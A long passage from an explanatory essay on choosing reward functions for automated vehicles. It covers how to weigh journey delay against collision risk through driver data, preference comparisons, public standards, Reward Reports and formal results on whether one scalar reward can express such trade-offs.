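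Suppose a driver passes the van in the crossing example at the middle speed. If time is valued at $20 an hour, that choice is consistent with any collision price between $278,000 and $1.94 million, the range worked out under the first view. Records of the same driver's choices at crossings with different delays and risks would narrow the range. Ashenfelter and Greenstone applied similar reasoning to states that raised their speed limits.

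But people often drive badly. *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) cites an estimate that over 40% of fatal crashes in the United States involve some mix of alcohol, distraction, drugs and fatigue. A program that learns from everybody's driving also learns from these drivers and from everyone who speeds.

Sober drivers who misjudge the danger cause a less visible error. Suppose a driver values a collision at $1 million but believes the risk at each speed is a tenth of its true level. Slowing from the fast speed to the middle one then seems to avoid 0.6 cents' worth of danger and lose 1.7 cents' worth of time, so the driver stays at the fast speed. A program that uses the true risks to interpret this choice will estimate that the driver values a collision at less than $278,000. The estimate is too low because the driver misjudged the risk, and a car that uses it will pass the van fast even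 though the car's own risk estimates are correct.

Designers can exclude some drivers from the data. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the British government's consultation on safety principles for self-driving cars, proposes that any data from human drivers should be "sufficiently representative of GB drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". This would exclude drunk and speeding drivers, but a driver who obeys every rule can still misjudge how often people step out from behind vans. The filter also changes whose trade-off the program learns, because legislators made part of the choice when they set the speed limit. Drivers who keep to the limit show how they weigh time against risk only at speeds below it.

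Driving records also leave out anyone who wasn't driving. A parent who walks a child to school by a longer route because the short one feels dangerous is trading time for safety, but that choice doesn't appear in any car's data.

### Weights from choices between two drives

Asking people avoids some of these errors, since the question can state the true risk. The usual method shows somebody two drives, A and B, and asks which is better. To turn the answers into weights, the program needs an assumption about how answers depend on the weights, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

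$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot\Phi_A-w\cdot\Phi_B)}}$$

The left side is the probability that the person prefers A. Φ lists the total of each feature over a drive, *w* lists the weights, and their product is the return of the drive. The probability is 50% if both drives have the same return and about 73% if A's return is higher by 1. The program chooses the weights under which the collected answers are most probable.

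Suppose 100 people compare the three speeds at the crossing. They all know the figures, and 69 of them prefer the middle speed to the fast one, while 58 prefer it to the slow one. Let δ be the penalty for a second of delay and κ the penalty for a risk of 1 in 100 million. The model then gives

$$6\kappa-3\delta=\ln\frac{69}{31}\approx0.80,\qquad 7\delta-2\kappa=\ln\frac{58}{42}\approx0.32$$

so δ is about 0.098 and κ about 0.182. A risk of 1 in 100 million counts as much as 1.86 seconds, which puts the price of a collision at about $1.03 million. If 50 people instead of 58 had preferred the middle speed to the slow one, the price would have been $1.94 million. Eight people changing one answer would nearly double it, so a designer needs many more answers than this before relying on the result.

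Collecting more answers doesn't help when people disagree about values. Suppose half of the people price a collision at $200,000 and the other half at $3 million, and they answer accordingly. The first group always prefers the faster of any two speeds and the second group the slower, so every comparison splits 50 to 50. Because the model treats all variation in the answers as noise around one set of preferences, the equations then give zero for both weights, as if nobody cared about delay or collisions. A designer could fit separate weights for the two groups, but the car can pass the van at only one speed, and the data don't determine which group's preference it should follow.

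People may also not be able to answer such questions. If they watch recordings, almost every drive at any of the three speeds shows a car passing a van without incident. If they read the figures, they have to compare 4 in 100 million with 10 in 100 million, and few people have an intuitive sense of either number.

### Imagined trips on a highway

To learn from recordings how much people dislike dangerous driving, somebody first has to record dangerous driving. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) avoid this by asking about trips that nobody has driven. Their method, called EARS, works as follows:

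1. One language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. They list objectives that people might have, drop those that the available data can't measure, and write a short program to measure each of the rest.
2. The models guess the lowest and highest total that each of these features could reach over a whole trip, which lasts 300 steps in the highway task.
3. EARS invents trips by drawing a random total for each feature from its range.
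4. It picks two imagined trips that differ in at most two features, choosing a pair whose ranking is still uncertain.
5. A labeller picks the better trip, and EARS updates the weights and goes back to step 3.

An imagined trip is only a list of totals, and many imagined trips are ones no car could drive. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that a preference between two impossible trips can still reveal the weights. Step 4 reduces the number of questions needed. For example, if earlier answers at the crossing have narrowed the price to between $278,000 and $1.94 million, a good next question is whether 5 seconds of delay are worth a risk reduction of 3 in 100 million. The answer shows whether the price is above or below about $926,000.

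The features matter as much as the weights. In a separate task, giving insulin to diabetes patients, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues skipped the conversation between the models and used the raw sensor data as features. On the scale explained below, where 1 is perfect, the results fell from 0.74 to 0.44 for one target and from 0.71 to 0.07 for another. If the models leave out a feature, such as the fear of a pedestrian who has to jump back, it gets no weight, however many questions people answer.

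In the highway task, a program controls a fleet of simulated automated vehicles where traffic merges. Researchers had already written two reward functions for this task, and the experiment tested whether EARS could recover each one. One is a weighted sum that rewards traffic for staying near a target speed and subtracts penalties for harsh acceleration and for following less than a second behind the vehicle ahead. The other rewards only the average speed of all vehicles, and the section "How driving rewards written as weighted sums fail" describes a known failure of this reward.

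To measure alignment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ranked 500 simulated drives by the learned reward and by the target reward, then scored how well the rankings agreed, from −1 (reverse order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). For comparison, they asked a language model to write a reward function directly. Both methods used the same description of the goals, which was either realistic, like one a careful person might write, or very detailed, stating the trade-offs in the target reward.

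| Description | Target reward | Written directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | speed, gaps and smoothness | 0.27 | about 0 |
| Detailed | speed, gaps and smoothness | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Realistic | speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Detailed | speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Both methods did well when there was nothing to trade off. When speed had to be weighed against safe gaps, the best score was 0.27, meaning the learned reward and the target ranked about 64% of pairs of drives in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing. The realistic description called for a "sweet spot" between speed, smoothness and safe gaps but didn't specify how much speed a wider gap was worth, so a model had to make up the rate. The detailed description included the rate, but the results were still poor.

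No human answered any of the questions. For the EARS results in the table, a language model read the description and chose between the trips, by majority vote over three attempts. In other experiments the labels came from the target reward function, and with 1,000 or 2,000 of them EARS scored 0.90 on the speed-only target. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that, with these labels, EARS also did substantially better than direct writing wherever direct writing did badly. But the target reward can score only real drives, not imagined ones, so they fitted a stand-in for it. They fitted it to the same 500 drives that they later used to measure alignment, which probably inflates the result.

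The method may be useful for collecting people's preferences, since it needs no recordings of dangerous driving and few of its questions are wasted. So far the experiments show how well it recovers a formula that an engineer wrote. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason about trips that couldn't happen.

### What people say about careful driving

The British Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* reports on six deliberative workshops in three places, in which participants learned about the subject and discussed it before giving their views. Researchers asked them whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver, which is the legal benchmark for human driving. The researchers were not trying to learn a reward function from the answers.

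According to the summary in *Automated vehicles*, support for the benchmark was moderate, and it grew when people understood that the benchmark was higher than the standard of an average driver. Many found its wording ambiguous. They tended to explain it through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and driving at a suitable speed for the conditions, rather than statistics or outcomes. One suggestion was to use the advanced driving test.

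This is awkward for a method that needs weights. "Slow down when you can't see" is sensible advice at the crossing, but the middle and slow speeds both follow it, so it doesn't settle which to choose. The workshops suggest that people who choose their own terms will describe a good driver and leave the designer to work out the numbers. They don't show that people lack a rate of exchange, since nobody asked them for one.

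### Roff's case against trolley dilemmas

Public debate about the ethics of self-driving cars has often focused on versions of the trolley problem rather than on this trade-off. In the original problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Many writers have adapted this to ask whom a car should hit when a crash is unavoidable, and surveys have asked whether it should sacrifice its own passenger (these surveys are discussed again in "Whose time and whose risk are counted"). In a paper for the Brookings Institution, the researcher Heather Roff calls this focus a distraction from more important design choices.

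Her argument starts from how the cars differ from the bystander, who makes one choice and knows what each option will do. A car makes a long sequence of choices from incomplete sensor data, and each choice only changes the probabilities of what happens next. She expects most autonomous cars to use a partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which a program acts on its estimate of the situation and updates that estimate after every observation.

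Roff then points out that engineers can't use learning to find the right answer in trolley cases. To teach a program what to do, they would have to simulate many variants and score the outcomes, which requires deciding first which outcome is right. Surveys don't settle that question, because they show what people think, which may differ from what is right. The same objection applies to learned weights. Roff adds that people don't choose consistently under risk, citing well-known experiments in which their choices break the rules of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice between gambles.

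Roff thinks the important ethical decisions are which objectives to choose and how the software resolves conflicts between them, for example between saving energy and keeping passengers comfortable. Her list of values goes beyond collisions and delay to include privacy, fairness and who gets access to transport. She worries that delivery by self-driving car will mainly serve wealthy districts and do little for poor areas without a supermarket, and that cities will put up barriers against pedestrians to keep the cars moving.

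The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom she answers, defends trolley cases as a way to isolate particular assumptions, such as whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. The rulebook test described under the third view gives him some support, because the planner had to choose between two collisions and the ranking its engineers had written determined which vehicle it hit. So engineers may settle such cases even if they have not thought about them.

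Still, Roff seems right that most of the harm comes from ordinary driving, where nobody would recognise any single decision as a moral dilemma. If a fleet passes hidden crosswalks like the one in the example a billion times a year, driving at the fast speed instead of the middle one causes about 60 more collisions a year.

Her paper tells a reward designer which decisions need public attention, but it gives no weights and no procedure for agreeing on any.

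### Gilbert and Reward Reports

Thomas Krendl Gilbert has worked on the procedure. He was a doctoral student at Berkeley when CHAI, a research centre there, announced his *Mapping the Political Economy of Reinforcement Learning Systems: The Case of Autonomous Vehicles* in *Tom Gilbert Publishes Simons Institute White Paper* (2021). *The Political Economy of Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a set of slides from COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, credits him with asking where the reward hypothesis reaches its limits in a given domain. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step.

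Seconds and collisions fit fairly easily into a reward that scores individual drives. A neighbourhood's wish to be consulted before taxis start using its streets as a short cut is harder to include, because consultation doesn't make any individual drive better or worse. If some of what people want from the cars is like this, better weights won't provide it, and people will also need institutions.

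A follow-up white paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), argues that public agencies could intervene in complex systems that used to be too opaque to deliberate about. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a template. A Reward Report states what a system optimises, why its designers chose that, whom it affects and what evidence would change the designers' minds. The designers keep updating the report after the system goes into use, and a changelog records each change and the reason for it. The report needs updating because a program that keeps learning can change its own surroundings. Other kinds of documentation mostly describe a finished model.

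In one worked example, a learned controller recommends accelerations to connected automated vehicles near a motorway exit between Oakland and Berkeley. Its reward covers collision avoidance, steady speeds and safe following distances. The stakeholders agree on the reward parameters. About every six weeks, the two cities' public works departments meet Caltrans, which runs the controller, and can contest its performance. Caltrans then retrains it. Any collision or near miss also triggers a review, and a new city ordinance or a change in the mix of vehicles can trigger one.

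The report includes technical settings that would otherwise be easy to miss. It gives the discount factor as 0.999 and explains that a reward about 700 steps away, or slightly over two minutes, therefore counts half as much as an immediate one. Discounting can act as a hidden penalty for delay, as it did in the reward of Li and colleagues in the first section. Because the report explains the discounting, a city official could at least ask about it.

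The most instructive entry concerns diesel vehicles, which the controller has slowed down and made more congested since the first version. The report first mentions the problem in version 0.3 but doesn't list it as a known failure until version 0.6, after complaints from the public. By then there is a task force and two proposals, to retrain the controller or to have a neighbouring city restrict diesel traffic on residential streets, but neither has been carried out. The process does find a group that the reward overlooked, but only after the controller has delayed those drivers for several versions, and one of the two proposals would change the drivers' behaviour instead of the controller's.

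The process also gives some people more influence than others. In their example, Gilbert and colleagues name cyclists, bus passengers and homeless pedestrians as people whom the controller might treat unfairly, but they give the right to contest its decisions to the city departments. The public may comment if the cities invite it to, and Caltrans decides which comments go into the record.

A designer who wrote a Reward Report for the crossing would publish the $1 million price, the 3 seconds of delay it leads to, and the price at which the car would slow down further. The template doesn't specify what the price should be, but it would let the street's residents find out what it is and object, provided somebody has to listen to them.

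### The British standard

Governments also state how safe a car has to be, and such a standard can bind a company in a way that a published report can't. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. Before the Act, the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland had put three possible standards to the public:

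- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault
- safer, overall, than the average human driver

Everyone who responded wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. The choice of standard matters at the crossing. Suppose 80% of drivers pass the van at the middle speed, with a risk of 4 in 100 million, and 20% pass at the fast speed. The average risk is then 5.2 in 100 million, so a car could be safer than average but riskier than the careful drivers. The fault-based standard is closer to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which also distinguishes causing an accident from being in one.

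The draft principles of June 2026 set careful and competent driving as the minimum standard. The government considered a higher standard but concluded that nobody had defined one and that requiring one would delay the cars and the safety benefits it expects from them. It also decided against a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British fleets will be too small for some years to show whether they meet such a target, and collision statistics arrive too late to help decide whether to allow a car on the road.

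So officials will look at behaviour instead. The ten draft principles require a car to obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and behave predictably, among other things. One requires it to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which would stop a company from making its passengers safer at the expense of cyclists. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, a British charity, sees a similar danger in how officials measure safety. In its response to the government, it warned that overall comparisons with human drivers can mask important differences, since people's driving varies with experience, impairment and conditions.

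For a reward designer, the standard acts as a limit of the kind described under the second view. If careful drivers take the middle speed at the crossing, the standard rules out the fast speed. The designer could still set the collision price anywhere in the wide range that favours the middle speed. The standard also doesn't determine whether the car should slow down further, because none of the ten principles mentions journey time, though the consultation does report one warning that overly cautious cars could provoke human drivers to drive aggressively.

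It is still hard to say who counts as a careful driver. For a lane-keeping system, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. A designer could record such drivers at hidden crosswalks and learn a reward that would probably be safer than one learned from ordinary traffic. But knowing how to drive well by the rules of a test gives examiners no special authority to decide how much risk a pedestrian should bear.

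The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The British Insurance Brokers' Association, or BIBA (2026), expects the statement to go before Parliament in 2027 if the outcome allows. A United Nations regulation may take effect in early 2027, and its draft requires safety at least equal to that of a "competent and careful human driver". Designers in many countries could therefore soon be working from much the same phrase, with the same room for interpretation.

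### American standards in preparation

The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving yet. In late July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) said it would speed up work on the first such standards. A three-year, $5 million consortium will gather data and help write them, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The agency has not named an acceptable level of risk. A month before that announcement, it withdrew AV STEP, a separate proposal on the safety and transparency of automated vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

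American law requires vehicle standards to be strictly objective, so "careful and competent" would probably be too vague. A test might instead have a dummy step out from behind a parked van 8 metres ahead of the car, and the car would pass if it stopped in time. To do so, it would have to approach at no more than about 26 km/h, given the response time and braking assumed under the second view. Nobody would have to put a price on a collision, but whoever chose the 8-metre distance would be deciding how long passengers are delayed at every such crosswalk.

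An opinion article on the transport site Streetsblog calls for the standards to also cover exceptional situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. A manufacturer would have to show what the car does when its confidence drops and what a remote operator may order it to do. The article also suggests companies publish a plain-language account of how their cars behave around pedestrians, cyclists and emergency crews. Residents would learn more from that account than from a crash rate, but they would still not learn how many seconds the car will give up to lower the risk to someone crossing the road.

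Companies won't have to wait for the standards before deploying vehicles. In the same announcement, NHTSA allowed the robotaxi company Zoox to put up to 2,500 vehicles a year into commercial service for two years. This exemption may expire before the consortium finishes its work. The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, has also called for mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing (Holland & Knight, 2026). These measures would require a company to manage its risks and disclose what happened, but the company would still choose the weights in its reward function.

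## Can a single number express the trade-off?

A reward function requires whoever sets the weights, whether a company, a regulator or the residents of a street, to express the trade-off as a single number. Sutton's reward hypothesis, discussed under the fourth view, implies that this is always possible. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says that whether the hypothesis holds depends on what people mean by goals and purposes.

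The dispute can be split into three questions: whether one number can represent a consistent ranking of outcomes, whether that number can be a sum of rewards for single steps, and whether anyone can find it. A yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the next.

### The utility axioms

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer about rankings. They studied choices between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For example, passing the hidden crosswalk at the fast speed is a lottery with a 10 in 100 million chance of a collision and otherwise an arrival without delay. They proved that if someone's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions, called axioms, then each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility.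 Anyone who denies that one number is enough therefore has to reject at least one axiom.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply these axioms to reward functions. Some of the driving designs described so far break them:

| Axiom | What it requires | A design that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is better or both are equally good | a rulebook with two unranked rules |
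| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | comparing plans in pairs with a tolerance |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better | a limit on average risk |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | a strict safety-first ranking |

The theorem supports the way the first view treats risk, since averaging utility means multiplying each harm by its probability. But it doesn't support giving every second of travel time the same value. A ten-second delay may hardly matter to a passenger on most days but matter a great deal when it makes them miss a train, and a utility function can reflect that.

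Completeness allows indifference between two options but rules out having no preference at all. In the obstacle example under the third view, path c ranked above path d because it was shorter, while path b ranked neither above nor below either of them. No set of numbers can represent this ranking. If b had the same number as c, it would rank above d, and any other number would put it above or below c. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more generally that a reward function can encode only goals that we can compare and measure on a common scale. This may matter less in traffic than it seems, because the car has to take one of the paths anyway.

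### Safety first and the break-even point

Of three possible outcomes at the crossing, nearly everyone would rank arriving on time first, arriving ten seconds late second, and hitting someone last. Continuity then requires a break-even collision probability, at which arriving on time with that risk is exactly as good as arriving ten seconds late with no risk. If an hour is worth $20 and a collision costs $1 million, the break-even probability is 5.6 in 100 million.

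A strict safety-first ranking has no break-even point between collision risk and delay. Arriving on time is better than arriving ten seconds late if the probability of a collision is exactly zero, and worse if it is any higher. A utility function can't represent this ranking because it makes a collision only finitely worse than a delay, so saving ten seconds outweighs a small enough risk.

Supporters of the axiom think the ranking is mistaken. People who drive to a shop accept a small risk for a small gain, so they must have a break-even point even if they couldn't state it. A car without a break-even point would accept the hour's delay from the third view to cut risk by 0.001 in 100 million.

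Supporters of the ranking answer that it is coherent because it is complete and transitive. Bowling and colleagues mention that the mathematician Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom in 1953 and still obtained a theory of utility, in which each outcome has a list of numbers instead of one. Someone who believes that no convenience justifies endangering a stranger can fairly object that the axiom assumes this belief is wrong.

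In practice, a very high price has much the same effect as a strict ranking. A car that priced a collision at more than about $2 trillion would also accept the hour's delay. This seems to favour the axiom, since a designer who finds $2 trillion absurd has little reason to accept a strict ranking, which in effect makes the price infinite.

### Limits and independence

Bowling and colleagues use food to explain independence. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate, because the chance of chocolate is the same in both.

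A limit on average harm can violate this. Suppose the limit is 3 in 100 million. The slow speed has a risk of 2 and the middle speed has a risk of 4, so the car prefers the slow speed. Now suppose the car turns off before the crosswalk on half its trips and meets no risk or delay on them. Averaged over all trips, the slow speed gives a risk of 1 in 100 million and a delay of 5 seconds, and the middle speed gives a risk of 2 and a delay of 1.5 seconds. Both averages are within the limit, so the car now prefers the middle speed for its shorter delay. It drives past the crosswalk faster because of trips that never reach it, although the crosswalk is as dangerous as before.

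The same limit violates continuity. Taking the middle speed on half of all passes and the slow speed on the rest reaches the limit exactly and is better than always driving slowly. Adding any chance of the fast speed, however small, pushes the average over the limit and makes the mixture worse than always driving slowly, so no chance of the fast speed makes the two equally good.

Whether this is a defect depends on whether the limit applies to the whole fleet or to each pass, a choice discussed under the second view. With a fleet limit, only the average matters, so the change to the middle speed is not a defect. With a limit on each pass, the middle speed is unavailable regardless of other trips, and an ordinary reward function can rank the remaining speeds.

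### From a whole drive to single steps

Even if a designer accepts all four axioms and has a utility for every possible drive, a learning program still needs a reward for each step. The designer could reward each step by how much it changes the utility of the drive so far, but that reward might depend on everything since the car set off. Most reward functions are Markov, meaning they use only the current step.

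Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom to close the gap. Put the same step *t* in front of two possible drives. The axiom requires that the difference in value between the two longer drives is a fraction γ(*t*) of the difference between the original drives, where γ(*t*) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step. They prove that preferences meet all five axioms exactly when

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

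where *h* is the rest of the drive, *r*(*t*) is the reward for the step and an empty drive has a value of zero. This is the ordinary discounted return, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step. The result assumes a finite number of possible observations and actions. It also assumes that preferences between policies depend only on the drives they produce.

No Markov reward can express the following driving objective. A street has two hidden crosswalks with a stop sign between them. The residents want every car to pass both at the same speed, so that people learn what to expect, but they don't mind whether that is the middle speed or the slow one. Because the car has to stop in between, it reaches the second crosswalk in the same situation whatever its speed was at the first.

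Taking the middle speed twice must rank above middle then slow, so the reward at the second crosswalk must be higher for the middle speed than for the slow one. But taking the slow speed twice must also rank above slow then middle, which requires the opposite, so no reward can satisfy both rankings.

The example is adapted from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). The paper defines a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, as an order of preference among policies, or as an order of preference among sequences of situations and actions. It proves that under each definition there are tasks that no Markov reward can express, given a finite environment, policies without randomness and a fixed discount factor. One such task is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

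Such tasks also arise outside contrived cases. When Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, they nearly always found some sets that no reward could express. A reward could express a smaller share of the sets when the acceptable policies differed more from each other.

They also provide an efficient test for any given set of acceptable policies. The program:

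1. lists every policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one action
2. calculates how often each policy can expect to visit each situation
3. searches for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same return and every listed alternative a lower one, by the widest possible margin
4. returns those rewards, or reports that none exist if the margin is zero

The test requires exact knowledge of the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, which is a problem for a car that drives in more than one city.

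For the two crosswalks, though, a single number is still enough if the car records its speed at the first, because the reward at the second can then favour repeating that speed. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel's group later solved a similar example by enlarging the description of the situation.

A designer could also use two numbers. One score gives +1 for taking the middle speed at the first crosswalk and −1 for taking it at the second, and the other reverses the signs. If both totals must be at least zero, only the two consistent policies pass. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of policies that involve no randomness, some list of rewards picks out that set.

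### Ranks, caution and the ability to stop

Adding memory doesn't make every objective expressible as a single reward. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a single Markov reward can replace several objectives and a rule for combining them only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. It therefore can't express strict rankings or limits on average harm, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy already meets. It also can't express a rule that judges a policy by its worst objective.

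Skalse and Abate set a demanding standard, requiring the reward to put all policies in the same order as the rule does. It is easier to make one chosen policy the best. A designer can always do this if the policy isn't random and depends only on the current situation, by setting the reward to 1 whenever the car does what that policy would do and 0 otherwise. But the designer must then already know what the car should do in every situation. Skalse and Abate defend the higher standard on the grounds that learning programs rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. For example, after training, Bouton and colleagues' left-turning car stayed parked although a better policy existed.

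Skalse and Abate reach a similar result about caution. Most people would take $900,000 for certain over a 50% chance of $2 million, although the gamble is worth more on average. Skalse and Abate prove that, when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no new Markov reward can give a car similar caution by making bad drives count for more while keeping all drives in the same order. If two Markov rewards put all conceivable drives in the same order, one return is the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant, and this rescaling doesn't make a car more cautious. Memory does help here, as Bowling and colleagues note, because a reward can express caution about total returns if the car's situation includes what has happened so far.

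Some safety rules concern what a car *could* do, such as "always be able to stop before the crosswalk" or the following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Skalse and Abate show that a designer can find a suitable reward for such a rule in any single known environment, but that usually no reward works in all of them. For example, a speed that leaves enough room to stop on a dry road may be too fast on a wet one. The RSS formula takes braking rates as inputs, so the designer supplies the information about the road that a general reward doesn't include.

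### Why a reward can't insist on the mixed policy

The best policy under the second view's limit of 3 in 100 million splits its passes evenly between the middle and slow speeds. Its expected return is the average of theirs:

$$J(\text{mixture})=\tfrac12 J(\text{middle})+\tfrac12 J(\text{slow})$$

The mixture's return is an average of the returns from the slow and middle speeds, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. If the two returns differ, always taking the speed with the higher return beats the mixture. The mixture is among the best policies only when the returns are equal, which happens at the shadow price of about $1.94 million per collision. At that price, always taking the middle speed scores just as well, although it breaks the limit.

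*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that mentions autonomous car software as an example, compares this with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each option a third of the time, Alice expects the same winnings whatever she plays. But if she always plays paper, Bob can switch to scissors, so she should also vary her choices. Similarly, knowing the right penalty for a collision isn't enough to find the right mixture.

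The post also shows that the best mixture can depend on how often the car starts in each situation. A designer could look for a policy without randomness, but even checking whether any such policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that a reward that stays the same over time can't express a broad class of goals that includes such limits.

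### "Reward is enough" and its critics

Even when a suitable reward exists, someone has to find it. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, are sometimes read as saying that this is not very difficult. They propose that intelligence and all its abilities can arise from maximising a reward. Their best example is AlphaZero, which received +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing, and discovered new openings in Go without being rewarded for good openings. They expect that in a rich enough environment, many different rewards would lead to much the same abilities.

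In a footnote they distinguish this from the reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can represent every goal. The distinction matters for driving. A car trained with a collision price of $200,000 and one trained with $3 million might both become excellent at detecting pedestrians and judging gaps. They would still pass the van at different speeds, and the proposal doesn't help anyone choose between the two cars.

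Silver and colleagues claim that a scalar reward can represent both weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. The theorem on caution seems to contradict the claim about risk, but it covers only Markov rewards, whereas Silver and colleagues let the reward depend on the whole history.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that an intelligent system needs a list of rewards. Their mathematical argument rests on strict rankings and on the compromises that no weighted sum selects, both covered under the third view. Their design argument includes the example of a self-driving car, which has to limit travel time, energy use and the expected harm to its occupants, other people, animals and property. Its engineers are probably neither ethicists nor lawyers, and may not be responsible for how it is used, so other people will have to settle the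 trade-off and will need to see the options.

Vamplew and colleagues add that a suitable scalar reward may exist even if no one can write it down. A biologist can describe a squirrel as maximising its survival, but an engineer can't work out from that description how to make a machine behave like a squirrel.

They propose a cycle of review instead. Somebody first chooses from a set of policies, as under the third view. After the car has driven for a while, or after an accident, reviewers look at the results and change the trade-off, retrain the car or add an objective that everyone had overlooked. Separate scores also make an accident easier to explain. A single total shows only that the chosen action scored highest, but with separate scores investigators can see how much safety the car gave up and how much time it saved.

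The argument about design is the more convincing part of the reply, but it is an objection to combining the objectives before training and discarding their separate scores. It doesn't really rule out a single number, since whoever selects the policy still has to weigh the objectives. A company that follows the first view could address most of the objection by recording delay and risk separately and applying the price only when the car chooses.

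Later critics have mostly argued about intelligence. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that reward maximisation explains abilities such as language and learning. A forum post, also titled *Reward Is Not Enough*, gives an example closer to driving. A young bird needs a reward for singing well to learn its song, but the same reward also affects how the bird chooses to divide its time between practising and looking for food. A reward for smooth braking could likewise teach a car to brake well but also too often.

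Bowling and colleagues offer an efficient algorithm for finding the reward, but it needs preferences that satisfy all five axioms. At the crossing, someone would have to say at what collision probability saving ten seconds stops being worth it. An answer of 5.6 in 100 million implies a collision price of $1 million, and 11 in 100 million implies about half that, but few people could say which they meant. Knox and colleagues found that designers in practice use trial and error, which can't easily distinguish a bad reward from bad learning.

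### Combining many people's preferences

Up to this point the preferences have belonged to one person. A street has many residents and a taxi has many passengers, so a designer also needs a way to combine their views. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a famous result about rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. No rule can do all of the following for every possible set of rankings:

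- give a complete and transitive ranking
- put one option above another whenever everybody does
- decide between two options only by how people rank those two
- avoid letting one person dictate the result

Majority voting fails because its results can form a cycle. Suppose a passenger ranks the speeds fast, middle, slow, and a resident ranks them middle, slow, fast. A second resident worries that gentle braking tempts people to step out, as in Wongpiromsarn's example, and ranks them slow, fast, middle. Two of the three prefer fast to middle, two prefer middle to slow, and two prefer slow to fast.

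The circle depends on the second resident caring about more than the delay and risk in the table. If everyone weighs only those two, each using their own constant price for a collision, majority votes can't form a circle, however many speeds are on offer. Suppose five people price a collision at $100,000, $200,000, $1 million, $2 million and $5 million. Three prefer the middle speed to the fast one, and three prefer it to the slow one, so the group chooses the middle speed, as the person with the median price would. Arrow's theorem is therefore a smaller obstacle to a vote on one price than to a vote on whole driving styles, which differ in many ways.

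Majority voting also ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose. If passengers outnumber pedestrians, they can win the vote at every crosswalk, even if each passenger saves only a few seconds. Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, which don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. A rule that compares the strength of different people's preferences can avoid the theorem's impossibility result.

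A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 shows what form such a rule should take. As Skalse and Abate summarise it, the theorem has three assumptions. Each person's preferences between lotteries follow a utility function, the group's preferences do too, and whenever everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent as well. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

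$$U_G=\sum_i w_i\,U_i$$

apart from a possible constant. Skalse and Abate's own theorem on weighted sums is analogous, with objectives in place of people.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't provide the weights. A utility function has no natural unit, so doubling all the numbers in a pedestrian's utility function doesn't change the pedestrian's own choices. But in the sum, doubling them has the same effect as raising the price of a collision from $1 million to $2 million, and the car changes from the middle speed to the slow one. Somebody has to decide how one person's delay compares with another person's danger. The first view compares them in dollars, which treats a dollar as equally important to everyone.

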